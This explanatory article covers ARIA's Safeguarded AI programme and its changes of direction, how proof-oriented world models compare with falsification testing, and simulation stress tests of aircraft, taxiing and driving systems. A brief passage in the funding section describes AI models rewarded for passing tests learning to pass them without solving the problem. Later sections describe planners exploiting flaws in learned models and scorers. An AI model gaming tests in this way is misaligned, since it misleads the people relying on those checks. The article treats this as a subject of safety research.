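In April 2025, ARIA invited bids for the machine-learning work in its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025). It offered £18 million to a single non-profit organisation, and another £1 million for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids, but warned that it might not fund anyone. ARIA called checking whether an action or plan is safe "a central use case" of the world model.

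ARIA eventually cancelled the award. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). The last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected, so he thought much of what the new organisation was supposed to develop would soon exist anyway. He already considered it more likely than not that no applicant would be good enough. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked what would happen if they stopped, he quickly agreed to do so. They made the decision close to the 1 October application deadline.

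The decision cut much of the programme's search work. The cancelled strand included adversarial search over unknown conditions and counterexample-guided training, the parts of the plan most directly aimed at finding and fixing unsafe policies. The tooling strand, which included the proof checker and the user interface, continued. Dalrymple did not say that proofs had turned out to be infeasible or that testing had turned out to be better.

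ARIA moved the £18 million into tooling. Dalrymple expected AI companies to use the tools to train models that write code together with a proof that it is correct. He prefers this to training on tests, because a model rewarded for passing tests can learn to pass them without solving the problem. This is much harder to do with a proof checker, since the proof has to cover every case.

### The 2026 thesis

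Dalrymple later became an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, became director. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis published in May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme changed course because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and would still end in late 2027 as planned.

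ARIA also dropped the second phase of its applications work, which would have deployed AI with safety guarantees in physical systems. It had hoped to show that companies could offer powerful AI in a much safer form than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false.

In the new thesis, search mostly helps people and AI systems find proofs. Ammann thinks it may be impractical to prove directly that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. One alternative is to train a second network to act as a certificate. For example, a Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of the grid. If that number always falls until the grid reaches its normal state, the grid is stable. An AI system proposes a function, and a checker tries to confirm that it has this property. If the checker finds a state from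 which the number rises, the AI system uses that counterexample in its next attempt. The grid may be about to fail in that state, or the proposed function may just be a poor one.

Ammann also wants tools that show people edge cases and counterexamples while they review a specification. If AI systems write the proofs and a small trusted program checks them, most of the remaining risk lies in the specification and the assumptions, so human reviewers should spend their time there. Searching for edge cases can reveal that a rule permits something its writers did not intend, even if the policy follows the rule perfectly.

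### Paying a red team to attack proven software

The cybersecurity work gives adversarial testing a budget of its own. In the call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA offered £20 million in total. Three to six "blue teams" would build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and one independent red team would receive £2–3 million to attack the results. The work would run in eight-week cycles:

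1. For six weeks, the blue teams build and verify their software while the red team watches.
2. For one week, the red team tries to break it, and documents any successful attack so that others can reproduce it.
3. For one week, the blue teams study the report and choose the next target.

ARIA wants attacks on proven software because a specification can be incomplete and a proof can rest on assumptions that fail in use. One of its example projects is a program that controls which devices may join a private network. The proof would show that each device can reach only the computers it is authorised to reach, but it would depend on the organisation issuing identities correctly. An attacker who obtained a false identity could get in without contradicting the proof.

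The red team's search differs from the falsification described in the previous section. If the proof is valid, the model contains no violation of the specification, so searching the model for one is pointless. The red team has to look for attacks that the model or the specification leaves out, which means it can't always use the specification to decide whether an attack has succeeded.

ARIA still treats the proof as the main product. It told applicants that it was not interested in projects "without meaningful formal assurances", and it made performance against the red team one of several measures of success. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, as a precedent. Its formally verified components withstood sustained red-teaming on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew on board.

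ARIA has since backed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The first attacks were due in October 2026 under the call's timetable, but ARIA's programme page so far lists only the projects' aims.

### Models of grids, supply chains and business processes

The original applications strand came closest to building world models that could be used for either search or proof. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for a first phase and planned £8.4 million for a second, which it later dropped. It asked the first-phase teams to work out what users needed and to draft models and specifications by hand, before the programme's own tools were ready. Nine teams took part, and ARIA let them finish their projects after it changed the programme's direction.

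Two of the teams were based at Oxford and planned to use their models quite differently, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, whose project was about AI that manages business processes, planned to describe those processes with probabilistic models and analyse them with PRISM, a verification tool that can calculate how likely a model is to reach a given outcome. Their project was mostly about proof, since it was meant to produce formal, quantitative guarantees, but it also included safety benchmarks.

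Thomas Morstyn's project, SAGEflex, was closer to testing. It concerned a future British power grid in which millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries adjust their use of electricity. Each device would learn to make its own decisions while working with the others. Grid operators have not adopted this approach because it lacks safety guarantees. Morstyn's team planned to write safety specifications, a series of test problems of increasing scope, and a software platform on which developers could compare their systems. An engineer could use the platform to search for failures even if nobody proved that the devices were safe.

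ARIA reports more about SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains that the start-up HASH led with Oxford computer scientists. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses of AI. In its report, HASH also lists representative synthetic data as a basis for modelling and experiments. The models and data are materials for simulation and could later support a proof. In its account of the project, ARIA mentions neither a proof about a supply-chain controller nor a failure found by searching the models.

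HASH has continued with pilot projects in industry. It also leads the programme's work on how people and AI systems interact. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, HASH is building on its experience of helping experts turn their knowledge into simulation models for this work. ARIA has also suggested clinical trials as a use since the beginning, and the 2026 thesis still lists them as a possible application.

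### What ARIA paid for

Most of the money went to proof, or to tools designed mainly for it. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists 22 projects on the underlying theory. ARIA asked them to define languages for world models, specifications, neural-network controllers and proof certificates, and to make sound overapproximations possible. Several project titles mention verification or certification, and none mentions testing or falsification. ARIA also planned to spend £14.2 million on the software and user interface for these languages, and later added the £18 million from the machine-learning strand.

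The red team's £2–3 million, at most about 5% of the £59 million, is the only sum that ARIA's calls set aside specifically for finding failures. More of the programme than that could help a search, because a simulator can use a world model written for a proof, and a tool for writing specifications is useful for both search and proof.

Search was part of the design from the beginning, but ARIA never planned it as the main use of the tools. The applications teams' published work is at too early a stage to show which use would have been more productive. The teams have produced models, requirements and specifications, and the next step would have been to train controllers and then search for their failures or prove them safe. A machine-learning organisation was supposed to attempt both, but ARIA cancelled it before choosing anyone to run it.

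## Is a model built for proof also a good model for testing?

The ARIA teams drew up world models for later use in either search or proof, but one model rarely suits both, because a proof needs a model that includes everything that can happen, while a useful test needs one that includes only what can happen.

The original proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, favours proof. Its formal definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to overapproximate those effects where feasible. A model built this way will usually contain some events that never happen in reality.

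An underapproximation has the opposite bias. It allows only things the real system can do, and possibly not all of them. A collection of recorded drone flights is one example, since every flight in it happened but many possible flights are missing.

| | Overapproximation | Underapproximation |
|---|---|---|
| **Some trajectory in the model violates the specification** | The violation may be impossible in reality | The real system can fail this way |
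| **No trajectory in the model violates it** | The real system is safe | The real system may fail in a way the model omits |

The bottom row assumes that somebody has checked every trajectory. If a search ran out of time before checking them all, the real system may be unsafe even if the model is an overapproximation.

A violation that occurs in the model but can't occur in reality is called a spurious counterexample. Most simulators can both produce these and miss real failures, because they leave some things out and get others wrong. A driving simulator might have no ice, for example, and let cyclists turn more sharply than any bicycle can.

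### A battery model that allows too much

In the battery example, hourly demand was 1, 2 or 3. Suppose the engineer had no records of demand and, to be sure of including the true values, wrote a model that allows any whole number from 0 to 6.

The repaired policy, which adds 3 whenever the late reading is 4 or less, keeps the real battery at 3 or more forever. This can no longer be proved in the wider model. The policy adds 2 in the first hour, so a demand of 6 would take the charge from 5 to 1. A second such hour would empty the battery.

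The wider model is even worse for testing. It allows 7^3 = 343 demand sequences over three hours. With the original, faulty policy, 214 of them violate the specification, but only one of those, 3, 3, 3, can really happen. With the repaired policy, 210 still violate it, and none of those can happen. An engineer who counted violations would see only a small drop, from 214 to 210, even though the repair fixed the only real fault.

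A search guided by the robustness score would do no better, because higher demand always lowers the score. It would find that a demand of 5 in the first hour takes the charge to 2, which is unrelated to the late meter. Training on such counterexamples would push the policy towards adding 3 every hour, even when the battery is nearly full.

A model that is too narrow causes the opposite problem. If the model allows only demands of 1 and 2, the faulty policy always adds at least as much charge as demand removes, so the charge never falls. The proof is valid in the model, but the real battery can still fail.

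### Proving that a bug is real

Computer scientists have formalized each column of the table. Hoare logic (1969) is used to prove programs correct, and Peter O'Hearn's *Incorrectness logic* (2020) presents a logic for proving that a program has a bug.

Let P be a set of starting states, c a program, and post(c, P) the set of states in which c can finish if it starts in P. The two logics make these claims about a set of final states Q:

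- Hoare's {P} c {Q} means that post(c, P) ⊆ Q, so every final state the program can reach is in Q.
- O'Hearn's [P] c [Q] means that Q ⊆ post(c, P), so the program can reach every state in Q.

For the faulty battery policy under real demand, the claim [charge 5] three hours [charge 2] is true, because the sequence 3, 3, 3 leads to a charge of 2. The claim [charge 5] three hours [charge 1 or 2] is false, because no real sequence leads to a charge of 1. The two logics are connected by the principle of denial, which says that {P} c {Q} is false if the program can reach some state outside Q from a start in P. Since the battery can reach a charge of 2, nobody can prove that it always finishes with at least 3.

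*Program analysis* (Bruni and Gori, 2024) reproduces a slide in which O'Hearn explains the practical difference. Proving a program correct means covering every path, though details along each path can be dropped. To prove a bug, one can ignore most paths but has to keep the details of the ones that remain. Falsification works in the second way, since it runs only a few trajectories but runs them exactly. Testers also want to know which starting states lead to an error, and *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023) describes a related logic that identifies them.

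The choice of logic measurably affects tools that look for bugs. Infer, which Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft use, is based on a logic for proving that bugs are absent. Engineers use it to find bugs, with rules of thumb for deciding when to report a failed proof. Le, Raad and colleagues built a similar tool, Pulse-X, on an extension of O'Hearn's logic (*Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, 2022). They ran both tools on a 2015 version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and counted how many of the reported problems OpenSSL's developers had since fixed.

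| Tool | Problems reported | Since fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer | 80 | 39 | 49% |
| Pulse-X | 26 | 19 | 73% |

Pulse-X wasted less of the developers' time, but Infer found twice as many bugs that were worth fixing. Only eight of the fixed bugs appeared in both sets of reports. Pulse-X also found 15 new bugs in a 2021 version, and the developers accepted all of them.

Much of the difference comes from how Pulse-X treats failures that may never occur. For example, a function that writes the number 10 to whatever memory address it receives will crash if the address is empty, but the rest of the program may never pass it an empty address. Pulse-X records this possible crash and normally reports it only if it finds a caller that triggers it. Similarly, a demand of 6 would make the battery fail, but the real system may never produce that demand.

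### Using spurious counterexamples to repair the model

The standard repair for an overapproximation is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, describe a fully automatic version for hardware and software designs:

1. Build a coarse model by merging states of the exact design that look alike.
2. Check every behaviour of the coarse model. If none violates the specification, the exact design is safe too, and the procedure stops.
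3. If there is a counterexample, try to follow it in the exact design. If this works, report a real failure and stop.
4. If it doesn't work, find where the counterexample first departs from anything the exact design can do, and split the merged state just before that point.
5. Go back to step 2 with the refined model.

One example is a traffic light that must always turn red eventually. A coarse model merges green and yellow into a single state, "go". Because yellow follows green, "go" can follow "go", so the model's light can stay at "go" forever. The real light can't, so this counterexample is spurious, and splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes it. On a Fujitsu chip design that two existing tools had failed to verify, the method found a subtle error after three rounds of refinement. *NeuroAbs* (2026), a paper on checking hardware, notes that a very coarse first model can require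 many more rounds.

Step 3 requires something more exact than the model. For a program or a chip, the full design is available, so the check can be conclusive. An engineer with a battery might have only two years of meter readings. If no reading exceeds 3, the engineer could narrow the model to demands from 0 to 3. Among three-hour sequences, the faulty policy would then fail only on 3, 3, 3.

Narrowing the range of demand makes the model much better for testing, but may make it unsuitable for proof. Two years of readings don't show that a demand of 4 is impossible, and if a new factory connects to the supply next year and raises demand to that level, the narrowed model will no longer cover it. The engineer can safely use the narrower range for both purposes if something enforces it, such as a fuse that cuts off any demand above 3. Otherwise, it makes sense to keep the wide range for the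 proof and use the narrow one for most of the testing.

For a physical machine, the more exact check is usually a detailed simulator or a trial on the machine itself. A simulator can also have errors, so testers have to measure separately how often failures found in simulation occur in reality.

### Speed, sampling and likelihoods

Testing also makes practical demands on a model that proof doesn't.

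A model used for testing needs to run quickly, because a search may have to simulate it many times. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) tests an industrial satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours. At that speed, a search that needs 1,000 runs would take about 58 days. Slow simulation doesn't affect a proof tool that reasons about the equations without running them.

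Menghi and colleagues avoided this problem by adapting abstraction refinement to testing. Their tool fits a fast approximate model to a few runs of the slow one and searches the fast model instead. Like Waga's tool, it replays each failure in the slow model and corrects the fast one if the failure is spurious. On five public models, it found 24% more violations than S-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, and took 31% less time to find them. On the satellite, it found violations of all three requirements, taking about four hours for each, while S-TaLiRo found none in four hours. But the fast model is not an overapproximation, so failing to find a violation in it does not prove that the satellite is safe.

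A simulator also has to determine what happens next. The proof that the repaired battery policy is safe used only the rule for adding 3 and the fact that the charge falls by at most 1 an hour. A simulation must also specify how far the charge falls each hour. Similarly, a policy that drives from camera images needs a simulator that generates those images, even if the proof's model contains only positions and speeds.

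The third requirement is a likelihood for each disturbance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests modelling human behaviour with nondeterminism, which gives no probabilities. If the model lets a pedestrian step out half a metre in front of a fast car, every driving policy will fail. A search will find this failure almost at once, and although the result is correct, it won't help anyone improve the policy.

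Likelihoods can make even an overly wide model useful for testing. Suppose the battery engineer guesses that the chance of a demand of 4, 5 or 6 is one in a million each hour. Any particular sequence containing one of those demands then has a probability of at most one in a million, while 3, 3, 3 has a probability of one in a thousand, so a search for the most likely failure would report the late meter first. The verifier can ignore the guess and still check the whole range.

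The guess doesn't need to be accurate to be useful here. It could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and the real fault would still come first. An error that large would matter much more if the engineer wanted to estimate how often the battery fails.

### Search exploits the errors of learned models

Nobody can write an accurate model of a busy street by hand, so developers increasingly train world models on data. A learned model usually has errors in both directions. A search tends to find these errors because it keeps the most extreme of many predictions, and those may result from either an unsafe policy or a mistake in the model.

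*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how badly this can fail in an experiment where a cart starts near the middle of a track. The left end has a small reward and the right end has a larger one, but a wall blocks the way to the right. A language model writes a program that imitates the track from sample runs, and the program passes its test if it reproduces those runs. A planner then uses the program to find the actions with the highest predicted reward.

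If a random run hits the wall with probability r, the chance that N runs all miss it is (1 − r)^N. At the wall's farthest position, r was 0.0024, so 100 runs would all miss it 79% of the time. Whenever the samples missed the wall, the language model wrote a program without a wall, and the program passed the test. The planner then drove the cart into the wall and left it there in every episode, losing nearly all the reward it could have earned, while a planner with the correct model went left.

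The test missed the error because the region in which it was provably informative contained only about 2% of the situations that the planner queried the program about.

This planner searched for high rewards and falsification searches for low robustness scores, but the danger is the same. In a model without the wall, a search could find that the cart runs off the far end of the track, which is impossible, and could never find a collision with the wall.

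More sample runs are not always enough. When the samples included the wall, or a similar stop on a pendulum, the language model GPT-5.x wrote the exact rule for it in 105 of 111 attempts. But when the obstacle was a two-dimensional region, none of 156 attempts recovered the rule, even though the samples included contacts with it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large enough, except in degenerate cases or when the model ranks every policy correctly. A search that chooses disturbances step by step is effectively choosing a policy for the environment, so I expect the same problem there.

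Exploitation isn't always severe, though. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners in learned models. All of them overestimated their results by similar amounts, and a planner that combined gradients with sampling exploited the model no more than sampling alone did. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual rewards on one task, probably because its planner planned only a short way ahead and replanned after every real step.

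Falsification rarely has those protections, because it usually simulates a whole trajectory without correcting it against real observations. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that received only the first real observation and then relied on its own predictions succeeded in 23% of episodes, or 36% when it looked further ahead. Errors also tend to occur where they matter most for testing. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) tested learned models of 26 Atari games and found that errors in predicted reward were concentrated at the moments when the player scores or the game ends, which are sudden events like a crash.

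### Learned models that a verifier can analyse

Some researchers want learned models that also support proofs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes models that estimate their own error and update the estimate as new data arrives. Suppose a delivery robot's learned model of a warehouse predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data.

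Delgrange also suggests that a language model could write the world model as a program in the language of a verification tool. The verifier would return counterexamples, and the language model would use them to revise the program or the specification. Testers could also read the program to see which assumptions a counterexample depends on, and use the error estimates to decide which counterexamples to check first. This is still a research agenda, and Delgrange notes that current error estimates often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. Those assumptions fit poorly with a search for failures, in which testers deliberately explore situations with little data.

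Another difficulty is that a learned model may capture correlations without capturing their causes. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of poor visibility and collisions. A model can learn that the two are associated without being able to predict what would happen if visibility got worse and nothing else changed. A search makes this kind of change when it adds fog to a scene, so it needs a causal model as much as a proof does.

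### When the specification is wrong

A counterexample can also be real but harmless. If a search reports a car for crossing a double yellow line to avoid hitting a person, the rule needs correcting.

*Case Study*, an account of verified manoeuvres for avoiding aircraft collisions, describes conflicts between a safety theorem and the advice of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots when to climb or descend. Later work added "safeable" manoeuvres, which are not safe by themselves but become safe if the system gives the right advice afterwards. The earlier, stricter criterion would count advice to make such a manoeuvre as a violation, even though the aircraft could still avoid each other.

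Search can exploit a faulty specification just as it exploits a faulty model, particularly if the specification is learned. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) trained scorers on preferences between robot behaviours and let a planner search for high scores. One scorer for a drawer task was 88% accurate on examples it had not seen, but its ranking of the planner's proposed plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. Ordinary accuracy checks therefore gave almost no warning of this failure.

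Testers can sort out these cases by first replaying the counterexample in a more exact model or on the real machine. If it doesn't occur there, they correct the world model. If it does, they ask someone who knows the application whether the behaviour is acceptable. If it is acceptable, they correct the specification; otherwise, they correct the policy. The first two outcomes also help anyone attempting a proof, because they reveal a loose model or a rule that forbids too much. A rule that permits too much is harder to find this way, since unsafe behaviour that satisfies the specification is never reported as a violation.

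### What testers can reuse

Testers can reuse much of a model built for proof, including its variables, equations, list of possible disturbances and the outer limits on each disturbance. They can also reuse the specification, though they may need to reword it so that its robustness score guides the search.

Testers who use a model built for proof have to add a fast program that can run the model, realistic inputs for the policy's sensors, and likelihoods or tighter limits for the disturbances. They also need a more exact simulator, or access to the real machine, to check what the search finds. This check matters even more if the world model is learned, because the search will tend to pick out cases where the model is wrong.

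## What have searches in simulation found, and did the failures occur in reality?

Searches in simulation have exposed failures in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, a neural network that steers a taxiing plane, self-driving cars, and robot arms. Most of this work did not go beyond simulation. In a few cases, researchers recreated the situation on a test track or in a laboratory to see whether the failure would happen there too.

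### Near-collisions between aircraft

ACAS X tells pilots when to climb or descend to avoid collisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it to replace TCAS, an older system that has long done the same on large airliners. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee and co-authors searched for near mid-air collisions between aircraft carrying an ACAS X prototype. As in the earlier example, a near mid-air collision meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

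The FAA supplied the prototype as compiled software, so the researchers could run it but could not see its internal state. They ran a copy on each aircraft in a simulated encounter. For encounters between two aircraft, they drew the starting positions from a statistical model fitted to radar records of American air traffic. The simulated pilots always obeyed ACAS X, five seconds after its first instruction and three seconds after any later one. The search controlled their other manoeuvres, favouring ones that were likely under the statistical model.

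The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The researchers chose starting positions that often lead to a conflict, and the search then looked for the most unfortunate manoeuvres, so these figures do not estimate the danger in service. In the other encounters, a near-collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed it.

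Several of the failures would hardly ever occur in practice. In some of them, two aircraft are about to pass at different heights when one pilot suddenly climbs or dives towards the other aircraft. Real pilots are even less likely to do this than the simulated ones, because ACAS X alerts them to nearby traffic before it gives any instructions, and the simulation did not include those alerts.

A more important failure involved three aircraft. The systems coordinate in pairs, and the messages between pairs could conflict so that all three aircraft received the same instruction and kept converging without separating vertically. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, so it was not just a simulator error, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

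The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. They searched from 2,700 starting situations for each kind of failure and found 28 trajectories in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. ACAS X tends to give its instructions later, which spares pilots unnecessary alerts but sometimes leaves too little time to stop a fast climb or descent. The comparison agrees with much larger random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%. The search results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X, and the standards body RTCA accepted the system in September 2018.

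### Failures that random testing would miss

The ACAS X search could use the distance between the aircraft to measure how close each attempt came to a failure. The search in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) could use only whether each attempt passed or failed. The researchers, at DeepMind, tested policies trained by reinforcement learning. One policy drove a simulated racing car and failed if the car hit a wall. Another kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if the humanoid fell. The search could choose the shape of the track or the humanoid's starting pose, but nothing that happened afterwards.

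Good policies fail so rarely that a search has almost no failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from the policy's training, when earlier versions had failed much more often. They trained a neural network on these records to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. The search then drew many starting conditions at random, ran the finished policy only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed.

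The table gives the expected number of runs needed to find one failure, as the median over five policies of each kind.

| Policy | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, random testing would take about 77 hours to find a failure. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. To have a 95% chance of seeing one failure, a random tester would need over 300,000 runs, which is more than the developers used to train the policy. Someone who did fewer runs could easily conclude that the policy never falls.

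A simpler method is to rerun the starting conditions on which the policy failed during training. For the humanoid, this took about 10,000 runs to find a failure, far fewer than random testing. But it found no failures for one of the five policies, because that policy had learned to handle those cases, though it could still fail on others.

The guided search also helped to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved at different points in training. Random testing could not distinguish between 36 of them, because none of the 36 ever failed. The guided search identified the weaker ones, and the version chosen using it was more than three times as reliable as the typical choice under random testing.

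This approach depends on the finished policy failing in the same kinds of situations as its earlier versions. If a policy develops a new way to fail late in training, the predictor has no examples of it and may steer the search away from it.

### A plane that lost the centreline

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the plane is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) tested whether it did, using Scenic, VerifAI and the X-Plane flight simulator.

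Their Scenic program varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain, and the plane's starting position and direction. Because the plane could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, they relaxed the requirement: the plane had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

Random sampling was enough to find failures. TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55% of more than 4,000 runs, and the plane left the runway in 9%.

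Plots of the results showed that the network did badly in the dim light of early morning, and also about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses it and interrupts the painted lines. More surprisingly, it did badly on clear afternoons, when the runway was brightly lit. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the plane's own shadow came into view soon after noon and was much fainter under cloud. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon problem disappeared. They also reran the failures with the plane's true position in place of the network's estimates. The plane then always met the requirement, so the fault was in the network, not the controller.

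They then used the Scenic program to generate new training images and trained several replacement networks, with the same number of images each time.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random sample from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample from the program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Sample with extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

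Most of the improvement came from training on a wider range of conditions, and only a little from concentrating on known failures. The last network did better at the crossing but worse on the rest of the runway. Even at the crossing, the plane still tended to stray several metres.

Another experiment gave even less support for training on counterexamples. Fremont and colleagues took the network from the second row of the table, which met the requirement in 82% of runs, and trained it further with 20% more images. The rate rose to 85% with more images of ordinary conditions, stayed at 82% with images from a search that had concentrated on failures, and fell to 73% with images of the crossing alone. Although the search was good at locating the problem, putting 79% of its tests between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway after about 1,200 runs, the failures it collected were poor training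 material by themselves.

A network that fails 14% of the time is far from safe enough for an aircraft, though Boeing never intended this prototype for service. All the experiments took place in the simulator.

### From the simulator to a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested on a real car whether failures found in simulation would occur. They used laser scans and photographs to build a detailed simulation of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In their scenario, a self-driving car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates, and walks on. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The specification required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian.

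VerifAI ran 1,294 random variations, of which about 2% violated the specification. The researchers picked seven cases and ran each several times on the track. The car was a Lincoln running Apollo, an open-source driving system, and the pedestrian was a dummy on a motorised platform.

| Prediction from simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
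| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the first row, the car hit the dummy. It had braked, then kept inching forward while the dummy stood in the road.

On the track, 5 of 8 runs of cases predicted to be unsafe were unsafe, and 14 of 15 runs of cases predicted to be safe were safe. The eight runs covered only two cases, too few to estimate how often simulated failures occur in reality in general. But they show that the simulator was useful for choosing tests. If failures were as rare on the track as in the simulator, eight randomly chosen runs would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of including any failure. Track testing also takes a lot of labor, since eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs.

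The 14 safe runs are weaker evidence than they look, because most variations of this scenario were safe anyway. The exception is also worrying, because the car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres in one run on the track.

Repeating a case on the track often gave a very different result. In five runs of one case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation arose because the dummy had to be started by hand when a timer ran out. Some came from the driving system, which behaved differently even in repeated simulations of the same case. A single run, simulated or real, therefore gives only a rough idea of how dangerous a situation is.

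The researchers replayed the track data to find the causes. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four other unsafe runs, it kept switching between giving way and going first, and in the remaining one it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk round the car. These diagnoses cover only the track runs. A case could be unsafe both in simulation and on the track but for different reasons, and fixing the fault found in simulation would then not fix the real car.

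### A real car among virtual ones

At the University of Michigan, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested a real car in simulated traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. The car, also a Lincoln but running a different open-source system called Autoware, drove round empty test tracks. A computer added virtual cars to the car's sensor data, so it reacted as if it were in traffic, and crashes with the virtual cars hurt nobody.

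The virtual drivers mostly behaved like drivers in recorded traffic, but occasionally made a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. A neural network learned when they should do this. Almost every moment of ordinary driving is irrelevant to crashes, and in an early experiment the same learning method made no progress when it trained on every moment. It succeeded once Feng and colleagues removed the 99.3% of time steps that were not critical to safety. Some of the resulting crashes involved several cars. In one, a car cut in and made the test car brake, and 2.8 seconds later a second car changed lanes into the gap and caused a collision.

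Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in this traffic as in normal simulated traffic. To estimate the normal crash rate, the researchers gave less weight to crashes that followed more unusual manoeuvres. On a simulated two-lane highway, their estimate matched the rate found in 234 million tests in normal traffic. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests with this method, compared with 190 million in normal traffic.

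The reduction in tests was even larger with the real car. The estimate reached the same precision after about 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, compared with the roughly 25 million and 21 million that would have been needed in normal traffic. Nobody could run that many tests with a real car, so there is no direct check on these two estimates.

The test used the real car's software and handling, which removes some of the errors of a full simulation. The estimates still depend on how well the virtual drivers represent real ones, and they don't account for weather and other conditions that Feng and colleagues did not vary.

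Some evidence suggests that a learned traffic model can match real crash statistics. The model in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres at a roundabout where the real figure was 1.21. It also reproduced the mix of crash types and severities in police reports from 2016 to 2020. The test covered only simulated human drivers at one roundabout, and a self-driving car may crash in other ways.

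Feng and colleagues had suggested using near misses from their simulated traffic to train safer vehicles. University of Michigan Engineering reports that researchers have since trained a driving system on both simulated near misses and crashes, which improved the vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at Mcity, the university's urban track. Simulated failures were evidently much better training data here than for TaxiNet.

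### Robot arms in generated video

Engineers had to build the simulators in these studies, which is slow work and hardest for soft objects, liquids and people. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team tried replacing the simulator with Veo, a model that generates video. They trained Veo further on recordings of robots so that it could predict what a robot's four cameras would show after a given movement.

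A test starts with a picture of the robot's workspace and an instruction, such as to put some grapes in a box. The policy chooses the robot's next movements, Veo generates the resulting video, and the policy responds to what the video shows. This continues for eight seconds, and then a person watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

The team compared these predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. In familiar scenes, the video model ranked eight versions of the policy accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. The real and generated trials used the same scenes and instructions, so some of the failures in the videos must have been false alarms.

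Predictions were also useful for unfamiliar scenes. The team used an image editor to change the background, add a soft toy or replace the object that the robot had to move, and then recreated the edited scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The model correctly predicted that adding toys would affect performance least and replacing the object would affect it most. In the videos, many failures with new objects seemed to occur because the robot reached for a familiar object instead. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, which had appeared in its training data.

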